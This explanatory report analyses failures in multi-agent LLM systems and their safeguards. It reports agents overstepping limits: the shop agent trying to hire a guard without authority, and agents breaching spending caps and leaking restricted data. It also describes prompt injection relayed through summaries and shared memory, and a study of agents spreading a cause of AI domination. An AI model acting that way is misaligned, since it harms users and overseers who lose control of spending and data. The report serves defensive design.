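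Two more agents joined Claudius. Clothius designed and ordered custom goods such as T-shirts and stress balls. Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, to put more pressure on Claudius to perform. It had a tool for setting goals, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back to it in a shared chat channel.

In one message, Seymour Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, required its own approval for every financial decision and banned prices with a margin below 50%. The margin rule mattered because revenue is another proxy measure, and a shop can reach a revenue target by selling everything at a loss. The message also gave revenue so far as $2,649.20 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when the gap should have been $12,350.80. This small error hardly matters in an office shop, but a supervisor that makes arithmetic mistakes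 is a poor safeguard against another agent's accounting errors.

The business did improve. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Discounts fell by about 80% after Seymour Cash arrived, and the number of items given away halved.

The supervisor, Seymour Cash, also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and Anthropic points out that both gave up the revenue entirely. It refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. A report that covered only discounts would have made the supervisor look successful while missing much of the money the shop was giving away.

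Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive, whose supervision might even have hindered it. The company can't be certain, because it changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and staff gradually tired of pressing for discounts. Measuring the supervisor's effect would require comparing similar shops with and without one.

A likely reason for the poor supervision is that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. They sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of running the business. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds, and neither raised the 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told them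 about the law.

Anthropic found that procedures helped more. It instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic thinks Clothius also did well partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's. The raincoat campaign needs a similar procedure, such as checking reported sales against orders before moving any money, because a supervising agent that read only the measuring agent's report would have approved the move to X.

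Even with these changes, the agents were easy to manipulate. After one employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to employ anyone. In a vote to name the chief executive, another employee claimed without evidence to speak for a whole part of the company. Claudius accepted this and eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir was the shop's actual chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to step in.

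Much of this pressure came from colleagues deliberately testing the system, so ordinary customers would probably cause less trouble. But an agent that buys advertising or runs a shop on the open internet will also meet people who can profit from its mistakes. Anthropic handed the shop over to Wall Street Journal reporters for a test outside its control, and they too found ways to get free goods.

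## Catching errors before other agents build on them

The raincoat shop lost money because its buying agent treated another agent's figure as a fact. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can adopt a false claim. It can repeat the claim, or it can reach a conclusion that depends on the claim without stating it. The buying agent did the second. Spending another $6,000 on channel X made sense only if a sale there cost $50, but the agent could decide to spend it without mentioning how the sales had been counted.

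Errors are hard to find once other agents have drawn conclusions from them. If one agent wrongly reports "40 sales from X", a second might conclude "X is our cheapest channel" and a third might recommend "scale up X". A search for the wrong number would find only the first agent's message.

### How errors add up in a chain

Suppose a job has 20 steps, each of which depends on the one before and succeeds 98% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is

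$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

One run in three therefore contains an error, even though each agent is right 49 times out of 50.

A verifier is a test, program, agent or person that checks a result before other agents use it. If a verifier catches and repairs 80% of the errors at each step, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the whole chain succeeds 92% of the time. Alternatively, three agents could attempt each step and go with the majority. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens with probability

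$$3(0.02)^2(0.98) + (0.02)^3 \approx 0.0012$$

| Check at each step | Errors per step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 67% |
| Verifier that repairs 80% of errors | 0.4% | 92% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.12% | 98% |
| Majority of three, half of each agent's errors common to all three | 1.03% | 81% |
| Majority of three, all errors common to all three | 2% | 67% |

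If all three agents always make the same mistake, voting triples the computation without improving accuracy. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their reliability formulas assume independent errors, and they justify the assumption by giving each run different random settings. Varying the settings can help with occasional slips, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

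A verifier can also make things worse by turning correct results into wrong ones. If the verifier in the table did this to 1% of the correct results it checked, the chain's success rate would fall from 92% to 76%. At about 1.6%, the verifier would provide no benefit.

### What goes wrong in real runs

To find out how multi-agent systems fail, researchers read traces, the records of what the agents wrote and did during a run. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used 150 traces to develop a list of failures called MAST in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Their human annotators agreed closely on the labels (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The full collection has more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled them.

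MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups. The descriptions below follow *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), and the shares are from the current version of the MAST paper, as cited by Elina (2026) in *Maat*.

| Group | What goes wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Agents violate the task or their roles, or have no rule for when to stop | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Agents restart conversations, drift off the task or ignore one another's input | 32.3% |
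| Task verification | Nobody checks a result properly, or the check wrongly passes it | 23.5% |

Better checking might prevent more than the quarter of failures in the last figure. A failure caused by an agent disobeying its instructions belongs to the first group, but a good check might still have stopped that agent's work from going any further.

The percentages also come from old models. Buteau's *multi agent systems fail like organizations* lists GPT-4-series models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. *MASIF* (2026), which reuses 1,048 of the traces, shows that at least two of the systems ran on GPT-4o. These models are more than a year behind those of late 2026, and Anthropic deprecated Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, so current agents may not fail in the same proportions.

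MAST's categories of failure have held up better than its percentages. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running newer models, though not the newest. With Gemini 3 Flash, an agent wrongly approved a faulty result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. For all three models in the study, this type of failure distinguished failed runs from successful ones more clearly than any other.

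But MAST doesn't cover every type of failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures that developers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 63% were of types with no counterpart in MAST, though MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST also assumes a shared orchestrator and workspace. MAST has no category for a team that fails because its agents keep their information private and nobody discovers that one of them could have done the job.

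### Why groups keep their mistakes

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues had groups of agents answer questions and then revise their answers over several rounds of debate. They examined what agents said to one another in 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer and sorted the errors into six groups: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence.

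Agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of these debates, and 83.4% had a problem with how the group reached agreement. The first figure is unsurprising, because a group that ends with the wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct itself. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Of those, 91.2% also contained at least one error, but the groups had usually corrected their mistakes. Reasoning errors were equally common in both sets, at 35%.

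Things often went wrong in the second round, because agents then saw one another's answers for the first time. Individual reasoning errors became less common, but agents began to agree too early. Once they had agreed, they were more likely to ignore a correction or a tool's result.

Debate still did more good than harm to the majority's answer. In the paper's overall figures, groups that started with a wrong majority ended up right about a third of the time, while groups that started with a correct majority ended up wrong about 9% of the time. But groups overruled correct minorities more than twice as often as those minorities changed the group's answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

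Pitre and colleagues also compared different designs on the same questions. Giving agents a way to look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts. Neither increasing the number of agents from three to seven nor assigning explicit roles made a significant difference. The agents ran on open-weight models, some very small, and they only debated answers. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents that write software or share files, where a mistake can persist in a file that no agent is discussing.

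### Does a team multiply errors?

"Error amplification" ordinarily means the ratio of a team's error rate to a single agent's on the same work. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team and reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times (95% interval 14.3 to 20.1), while centralised teams amplified them 4.4 times (3.8 to 5.0). They attribute the difference to an orchestrator's ability to catch a worker's mistake before combining the results.

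The numbers are estimates, based on the tokens in each trace, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't show that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes. It's hard to know what the estimate measures in an independent team, since the agents never communicate and the same paper therefore records no coordination failures there.

Kim and colleagues put the ordinary ratio of error rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks, independent teams 63.0% and centralised teams 53.7%. The independent teams' error rate was thus about 1.18 times the single agents' rate, and the centralised teams' rate was almost the same.

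The statistical evidence is also weak. Once Kim and colleagues' regression accounted for other features of the teams, amplification had no significant effect on performance (p = 0.658), and neither did its combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). A related term suggested that amplification does more damage where a single agent already performs well (p = 0.022), but it was no longer significant after a correction for testing 19 terms.

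The regression could hardly have settled the matter, because it used one amplification figure per arrangement across all benchmarks. That left only five different values across 260 configurations, and other features varied along with them. It is still plausible that an orchestrator stops some errors. On the financial tasks, where figures are easy to compare, teams with some form of cross-checking made up to 31.4% fewer factual errors than a single agent. But the amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are not a sound basis for predicting how many mistakes a team will make.

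### How one false claim reaches every agent

Xie and colleagues model a false claim as if it were an infection. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on the claim in round $t$. Each agent that relies on it passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability $\beta$, and an agent that has adopted it drops it again with probability $\delta$. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j \to i}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

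The first part covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly pick it up from at least one of their sources. While few agents have adopted the claim, it spreads if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $A$ is the matrix showing which agents read which others' output, and $\rho(A)$, its spectral radius, measures how strongly the links feed back into one another. If five agents all read one another, $\rho(A) = 4$.

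For decentralised teams, the values that best fitted the experiments were $\beta = 0.37$ and $\delta = 0.025$. With five such agents, the left side is 1.48, about 60 times the right. A verifier that only checked messages would have to cut the chance of passing on the claim from 37% to about 0.6% to stop the early spread. The cut has to be this large mainly because $\delta$ is so low, meaning that agents hardly ever dropped the claim without help.

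The condition never holds in a strictly one-way chain, because nothing feeds back and $\rho(A)$ is therefore zero, but an error at the start can still pass to the end. Xie and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide for early analysis, not as a way to predict risk in a live system.

In one experiment, researchers gave the first agent an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six widely used frameworks they tested, every agent eventually adopted the claim, even in some teams that had a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent. In the two frameworks built around a hub, the claim reached every agent when it was given to the orchestrator, but only 10% to 16% of agents when it was given to a worker.

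The notice was part of the first agent's own instructions, which agents are designed to trust. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted plain false claims into ordinary messages. These rarely affected the final result, although in one setting they did 46.7% of the time. Claims that appeared to come from an authority spread far more often. The experiment with the notice therefore shows how far an error can spread when agents trust its source, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary errors spread that far.

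### Blocking claims that nobody has confirmed

Xie and colleagues' remedy is a software layer that intercepts each message, splits it into single claims, and compares each one with a record of confirmed claims. The software passes on claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, along with the conflicting evidence. It treats the rest as uncertain and, depending on the setting, either looks for evidence or passes them on with a warning, without adding them to the record.

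At the raincoat shop, the claim "X produced 40 sales" would be uncertain at first. With the stricter settings, the software would have to check it against the orders before the buying agent could treat it as established.

In tests with planted false claims, this method kept the false claim out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on the setting. When agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them, the claim stayed out in 32% of runs. Per usable result, the fastest setting used about 1.7 times as many tokens as self-review, and the strictest used about 4.5 times as many.

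Detecting errors helped little unless the flagged claims were also blocked. When Xie and colleagues left detection on but let flagged claims through, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no protection. But blocking too much is also a problem. A rival method that judged whole messages kept 79% of results clean, but only 11% of its runs produced a result that was both clean and usable.

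These tests were favourable to the software in one respect, because the researchers had built the collection of facts it checked claims against. A company may have no such collection for checking the most important claim.

### Choosing a check

An ordinary program is usually the best verifier when a rule can settle the question. It is cheap to run, and it doesn't reproduce a language model's misunderstandings unless a model wrote it. Elina gives the example of an agent that offers a 40% discount when the customer's contract allows only 10%. The invoice's arithmetic is correct, so the next agent has no reason to reject it, but a program that checks the discount against the contract's limit can stop the invoice.

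Elina built Maat, a system that runs such programs whenever one agent hands work to another. She planted errors and compared teams with and without the checks in 522 trials across six simulated workflows, including insurance claims and hospital triage. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

The first version of the paper reported that teams with checks did better in all six workflows. Elina then found that some of the scoring programs had given full marks whenever Maat stopped a run, even for no good reason. Of 94 stops, 35 were false alarms. When Elina counted these as failed work, teams with checks did worse than teams without them in four of the six workflows. Elina works for the company behind Maat, which makes the published correction more persuasive than the original claim.

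The false alarms came from faulty checks, not from the agents, so developers should test each check on realistic data before relying on it. For example, a check should not flag a list as altered just because its items are in a different order.

Many questions can't be reduced to a rule, such as whether a summary has left out an important condition. A second model can judge these, but it will miss things. *MASIF* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to find faults in traces, and two people then checked a sample of 45 traces. They found 21 faults that the model had missed, in 11 of the traces. People miss things too, and both reviewers found only five of the 21.

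A reviewing model also needs to see the evidence behind a conclusion. In another forecasting case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, the later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found anything substantial. A reviewer can't rely on the agents' confidence instead, since Pitre and colleagues found that agents grew more confident during a debate even when they were wrong.

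Human review is the slowest option, so it makes sense to save it for questions only a person can settle and actions nobody can undo. The shop's owner may be the only person who knows that the website and the payment system number orders differently. Asking the owner one question before the $6,000 is spent would be more useful than having the owner approve hundreds of bids.

### Models that share blind spots

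Voting needs no rule or reviewer, but it works only if agents make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. Pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer, and the errors of more accurate models tended to coincide more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

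A majority vote can miss errors that models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice law questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

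The vote lost partly because the models shared errors and partly because it counted the weakest model's answer as much as the best one's. A vote among only a few strong models might have done better, but their remaining errors may also be more alike.

Using different models for different agents doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, single-model teams had more trouble recovering from errors, which fits the idea of shared blind spots, but mixed teams had more communication failures. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web-browsing benchmark. The centralised teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while the decentralised teams gained 2 points, mostly because of the stronger model.

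Checking an agent's work against a different source of evidence is a better safeguard than having a different model check it. Two models that read the same faulty sales report can both miss the error, but a bank statement would show how many customers had paid.

### Where to put the checks

Suppose the earlier chain of 20 steps with a 98% success rate has a perfect verifier, which can tell whether all the work so far is correct. If it finds an error, the agents redo everything since the last check. The table gives the average amount of work needed to finish.

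| When the verifier checks | Steps of work | Checks | Total, if a check costs as much as a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 30.0 | 1.5 | 31.5 |
| After every five steps | 22.1 | 4.4 | 26.6 |
| After every step | 20.4 | 20.4 | 40.8 |

Checking every five steps takes the least work here. If checks took almost no effort, as with a quick program, checking every step would be better. If each one took an hour of a person's time, checking less often would be better. The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is too optimistic when the error comes from a misunderstanding.

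Steps also differ in how much depends on them. An orchestrator's plan reaches every worker, so it is worth checking before any of them start. Xie and colleagues tested this idea by having their software fully verify uncertain claims only when they came from agents in central positions, such as those that combine results. This kept 93% of results clean, compared with 94% when the software verified every uncertain claim, and used just over half as many tokens.

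In a debate, a correct minority answer is most at risk when agents first read one another's answers. Recording each agent's answer beforehand preserves the minority view, and a verifier can then compare the evidence for each answer before the group settles on one.

A check at the end still has a purpose, because correct parts can fail to fit together, as the tool library's reservations and reminders did. But it may come too late to help much. With advertising, for example, the money has already been spent. When Xie and colleagues corrected an error at the second step of a software project, only one round of work had relied on it, but by the sixth step, nearly four rounds had. By then the plan, the code and the tests may be consistent with one another but not with the correction, so an agent has to change all of them.

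Frequent checks cause delays, as Cursor found with the agent that approved every change to its browser. One compromise is to let agents use the time during a check for work that is easy to discard, but make them wait for the result before they spend money, release software or change shared data.

### A million steps without an error

With enough checking, agents can complete very long chains of steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models working alone had made mistakes within a few hundred moves.

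Meyerson and colleagues gave each agent a single move to work out and only the information needed for it. Several agents attempted each move independently until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. The system also threw out responses with signs of trouble, such as bad formatting, because an agent that gets the format wrong may also have reasoned badly.

If each vote is correct with probability $p$, and the wrong votes all go to a single rival answer, the correct answer wins with probability

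$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If $p$ is 99%, the chance of completing all the moves without an error is about 34% with a lead of three votes and about 99% with a lead of four. The chance rises this much because the extra vote makes an error at each step 99 times less likely. A lead of four requires about four votes per move, or more than four million model calls in all.

The system solved the puzzle without error, using relatively small models. Meyerson and colleagues see this as a way to make large tasks reliable without waiting for better models. But the puzzle was unusually easy to divide and check. It has a known optimal method, and the researchers defined the steps in advance instead of leaving that to an orchestrator. Each move has a short answer, so software could count votes by exact match. Nothing outside the puzzle could change while the agents were working. The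 researchers acknowledge that a program could have solved it too.

The method also requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one at any step. Otherwise, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Given the raincoat shop's two sets of order numbers, most agents might well report 40 sales from channel X, and a vote would select that wrong figure.

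## Limiting what agents can tell one another to do

Checking a worker's result doesn't show whether the worker had permission to act on it. Suppose an office manager asks a group of agents to organise a training day and lets them spend $500. The worker looking for a room gets this message from another agent: "The hall on King Street is free on Friday for $180. Book it." The first sentence is information, but the worker can't tell from the wording whether the second is a suggestion, a request from an agent with no right to make one, or an order that the manager approved.

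The harness can label the message as coming from another agent, but the label doesn't show whether the manager agreed to it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names three kinds of principal for its models: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the models, and the users. In a multi-agent system, a principal's instructions often arrive in another agent's words.

### An opinion that turns into an approval

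Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested what happens to permissions and company rules when agents share office work. They built five simulated workplaces and ran each with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, for a total of 1,158 runs. None of the failures they found required prompt injection. For each failure, the researchers had other agents diagnose it and repair the workflow, then ran the repaired version 20 times.

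| Failure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' separately permitted payments exceed a shared cap | 47 of 60 runs | 0 of 20 |
| An official report adopts a powerful colleague's false claim | 24 of 120 | 0 of 20 |
| An email to a customer misstates whether a discount has approval | 38 of 150 | 3 of 20 |
| Restricted information reaches an employee who may not see it | 70 of 90 | 0 of 20 |
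| A contract bypasses the only reviewer who can check it properly | 149 of 240 | 0 of 20 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because all the repaired runs used one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with no failures in 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 16%.

The discount case shows how an opinion can become an order. A finance manager says in a meeting that an 18% discount looks fine to them personally. Only a pricing committee can approve it, and nobody has asked the committee. One agent summarises the meeting, others update the customer record and the sales forecast, and another drafts an email to the customer.

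The first summary left out the manager's hedging in 137 of the 146 runs that could be assessed. The customer record made this worse because none of the four options in its status field meant "one manager likes the idea". When the record and the summary differed, the agent combining them chose the more definite version in 41 of 50 cases.

Adding more fields to the record didn't help. With the extra fields, 12 of 30 emails were wrong, compared with 9 of 30 in the ordinary version. A simple rule to keep the less definite record when two disagreed cut the number to 5, and the agents still sent as many emails. With only 30 runs of each version, these differences could be chance.

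### How a $500 limit becomes $2,000

Authority can also grow when an agent copies it accurately. The orchestrator planning the training day starts four workers, for the room, lunch, printing and equipment, and writes "You may spend up to $500" in every brief. Each worker can stay within its limit while the group spends $2,000. If each of those workers passes the same limit to four more, the sixteen new workers could spend $8,000. In general, when every agent copies a limit $B$ to $n$ others through $d$ layers of delegation, the last layer can spend

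$$B \times n^d$$

The repair is to divide the limit instead of copying it. The orchestrator might allow $180 for the room, $180 for lunch, $60 for printing and $50 for equipment, and hold back the remaining $30. At every moment, the money already spent, $s$, plus the unspent part of every live permission, $b_i$, must satisfy

$$s + \sum_i b_i \le B$$

Each permission also has to expire with its subtask. Suppose the lunch worker stalls before buying anything, and the orchestrator starts a replacement with a new $180 limit. If the first worker's permission is still valid, the agents can now spend $650, and they will if the first worker recovers and orders a second lunch. Cancelling the old permission before issuing the new one keeps the total at $470. If the first worker had already paid a $40 deposit, its replacement should get only $140.

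Alternatively, all four workers can draw on one balance, so no one has to guess each worker's share in advance. The payment software must then check the balance and deduct the money in a single step. Otherwise, with $100 left, two workers could both read the balance and each spend $80.

Agents can exceed a shared spending limit even when the running total is in their context. In the compensation simulation by Ma and colleagues, five service agents dealt in turn with one customer. Each could pay up to $20 without approval, but the company's handbook capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter. No software enforced the cap. In about two-thirds of the 48 runs that exceeded it, the agent whose payment broke the cap had the total of earlier payments in its context. Only one of the 48 explicitly acknowledged the cap.

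In one run, three payments had already totaled $40. The billing agent looked up the total and paid another $10. The next agent looked up the new total, $50, and paid $15.

The simulation encouraged overspending. The customer was another model, told to ask different agents for money without mentioning earlier payments, and paying the customer raised an agent's satisfaction score. But agents exceeded the cap in 22 of 30 runs even under mild pressure to meet their targets, compared with 26 of 30 under strong pressure.

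The repair added up all of a customer's payments at the point where money left the company. It stopped every breach in the retest but left another gap. Sometimes the finance agent rejected a payment, and another agent then made it under its own $20 authority. The total stayed below the cap, but the payment bypassed the rejection. A rejection therefore has to apply to the request itself, whichever agent makes it next.

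### When the message seems to come from the boss

An agent can also influence another without formal permission. In a second simulation, a reviewing agent had to write the official explanation of a 47-minute payment outage. A colleague, played by GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongly blamed an outside supplier. The company's logs showed that an internal change had caused the outage, but the reviewer would see this only if it chose to open them.

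The reviewer received the same false conclusion, word for word, in every run. It publicly blamed the supplier in 2 of 120 runs when the conclusion came from an intern, and in 24 of 120 when it came from a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings. Grok 4.20 Reasoning repeated the vice-president's claim in 8 of 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra never did.

Most reviewers who wrongly blamed the supplier had opened none of the relevant records. Across all 480 runs, 42 reviewers opened none, and 37 of them blamed the supplier. Of the 438 who opened at least one, only two blamed the supplier. The models chose whether to look, so this comparison doesn't prove that opening the records would have corrected the 37.

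Ma and colleagues ran 48 more tests to separate the effect of the colleague's job title from the effect of the colleague's power over the reviewer. The error rate was 25 percentage points higher when the colleague had power, though a gap that large could still be chance (p = 0.07). The title alone made no clear difference. When the colleague had power, the simulation also counted opening restricted records against the reviewer's career. The result is therefore better evidence that agents respond to the incentives in their instructions than that they defer to senior titles.

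This matters for delegation because an orchestrator has something like a boss's power to assign work and decide whether a worker's result is acceptable. If the orchestrator includes a conclusion in its brief, the worker may be discouraged from checking that conclusion.

### Private information passed between agents

Money adds up, but permission to see information works differently. An agent that can open a confidential record may be answering someone who can't. If $P_{\text{asker}}$ is the set of facts the person asking may see and $P_{\text{agent}}$ is what the agent may retrieve, the answer should contain only facts in both sets:

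$$P_{\text{asker}} \cap P_{\text{agent}}$$

Computer scientists have called this the "confused deputy" problem since 1988. It occurs when a program with broad permissions uses them on behalf of a caller with narrower ones.

In the version by Ma and colleagues, an employee asks an assistant an ordinary planning question. The assistant can't open the relevant record, so it asks a specialist agent in personnel, finance or security. The specialist disclosed restricted facts in 73 of 90 runs, and the assistant passed them to the employee in 70. The specialist had a channel it could have used to ask what the employee was allowed to see, but agents used that channel in only six runs, and never for that question.

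The researchers deliberately made this set-up vulnerable. They told the specialist to trust the assistant and give complete answers, and the request carried no information about the employee's permissions. The 78% rate is therefore not an estimate for ordinary offices, but the experiment does show that agents given a way to ask about permissions may not use it.

Filtering the final answer for confidential text would not have worked well either. A search for exact matches found only 32 of the 70 disclosures, because the agents had paraphrased the rest. The fix that worked attached the employee's identity and a list of permitted facts to each request. Software took both from the company's records and rejected requests in which the assistant had merely typed the details into its question.

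An agent can also leave private information out of its reply to the user but send it to other agents. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, describe a scheduling agent that returned a harmless appointment confirmation after sending a patient's complete medical record to another agent. They tested five models on 1,000 invented cases from healthcare, finance, law and business. In teams, private information that the task didn't require appeared in 27.2% of final answers, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of messages between agents. Single agents exposed such information in 43.2% of their final answers, so teams did better on the output that users see.

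Private information leaked somewhere in 68.9% of the paper's runs. Checking only final answers would miss the leak in 41.7% of all runs, or about 61% of the runs with a leak. The abstract describes the 41.7% as a share of violations rather than of all runs.

El Yagoubi and colleagues count any unnecessary sharing inside the team as a leak, even if no outsider sees it. This is a strict standard, though privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR also require organisations to limit internal sharing. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, so the rates may be different now. But an orchestrator that forwards a whole file to a worker still exposes everything in it, however good the model is.

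### Instructions hidden in a document

Prompt injection happens when an agent reads some content and treats text in it as an instruction. In 2023, researchers described the indirect form, in which the text is in a web page or document that the agent opens for some other reason. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traces it to the fact that language-model applications cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from outside content, since both reach the model as text.

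When several agents work together, they can lose track of where an instruction came from. Suppose a worker opens a supplier's page that contains an instruction aimed at AI agents. The worker's summary repeats the instruction as if it were one of the supplier's requirements. The orchestrator copies it into a brief for a second worker, which is meant to follow the orchestrator's orders. The second worker has never seen the page, so it can't tell that a stranger wrote the instruction.

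Shared memory can carry the instruction further. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how corrupted text can enter one agent's private memory, move into the shared memory, and influence an agent that never saw the source. Inspecting the messages between agents would miss this. *Share-Borne AI Virus* examines assistants that have separate users, separate memories, and no direct connection. The problem spreads through documents that one assistant writes and another reads.

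*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one agent could persuade others to adopt a cause and pass it on. Six agents shared a programming job, and one started with instructions to spread the cause by direct message. The researchers had refined those instructions until they spread well. They counted another agent as converted only if, at the end, its memory file clearly promoted the cause.

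The cause of AI domination over people spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Agents that resist a harmful cause can still stray from their task. In one run, a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up whale conservation and started a project to preserve whale sounds.

Ideas spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to convince the rest. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the present threat real but limited, and they expect larger and more capable groups of agents to test such defences more severely. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes two of the three resistant models. The experiment also began with an agent whose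 instructions were already compromised, so it doesn't measure how often a stray document would start the spread.

Closing one route may not stop agents from passing on harmful goals. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers switched off agents' dedicated memory, some agents used shared files instead.

### What the communication standards settle

Two widely used standards cover part of this problem. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardizes how agents connect to tools and data. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, standardizes how agents find one another and exchange tasks.

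In the 2025 versions of Agent2Agent, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its name, provider, skills and accepted login methods. The provider can sign the card digitally so that others can detect a forgery. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool on the web require an access token, a digital pass that shows what its holder may do there, but this is optional.

These measures help establish which software is calling and whether it may use a service, but not whether the office manager wanted this particular hall. If four workers each held a valid token for $500, every payment would pass the check, even if the total exceeded the manager's limit. A token also stays valid when the worker holding it follows an injected instruction. Whoever runs the system therefore has to pass the manager's limits from one agent to the next and keep a running total of spending.

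A signed card also proves only who made a claim about an agent's skills, not that the claim is true. In Ma and colleagues' contract simulation, which didn't use Agent2Agent, an orchestrator chose among three reviewers based on their own descriptions of their abilities. Only the legal reviewer could open the company policies needed to spot the most serious fault, but the orchestrator chose a different reviewer in 62% of runs. Giving it a list of verified abilities reduced such choices by 23 percentage points. Relaxing the deadline reduced them by 57 points, so a lack of reliable information was only part of the problem.

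The reviewer's identity then reached the agent giving final approval in only 9 of 240 runs, because the summary form had no space for it. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. The lack of these standards is more serious between organisations, where no single company can look up every agent in its own records.

### What the protections cost

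A strong defence against prompt injection is to keep outside text away from any agent that can spend money or change records. A worker agent that can only read the hall's website and fill in a form could enter a price, a date and a number of seats. The paying agent would see only the form. If a field accepts only a number, nobody can use it to pass on an instruction, though the price entered could still be false.

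The form also blocks useful information that it has no field for, such as a warning on the website that the lift is broken. A field for notes would let the warning through, along with any injected instruction. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, an earlier study cited in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), found that defences against the spread of malicious instructions can also make agents worse at working together.

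Narrow permissions cause smaller but more frequent delays. If the hall costs $190, the worker with a $180 limit has to stop and ask the orchestrator. The orchestrator can release $10 from its reserve without asking the manager, because the total stays within $500. Only a plan that exceeds the total needs to go back to the manager.

Asking the principal is slow, and the answer can get lost. In one version of the discount simulation, agents had to consult the approver about large discounts. The approver took part in 29 of 30 runs, but 7 emails to customers were still wrong. In one run, the approver said yes, but a later summary contained the false claim that nobody had asked, and an agent sent a second request. An approval is safer in a record that includes the exact action, the amount and an expiry date, and that the payment or email software reads directly.

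The person also needs enough context to give a meaningful answer. Anthropic acknowledges that workers running in parallel make it harder for users to understand and steer what is happening. A manager who is asked "Approve $180?" by a worker they have never heard of could easily say yes without thinking. One request listing all four purchases would take less of the manager's time and show the total.

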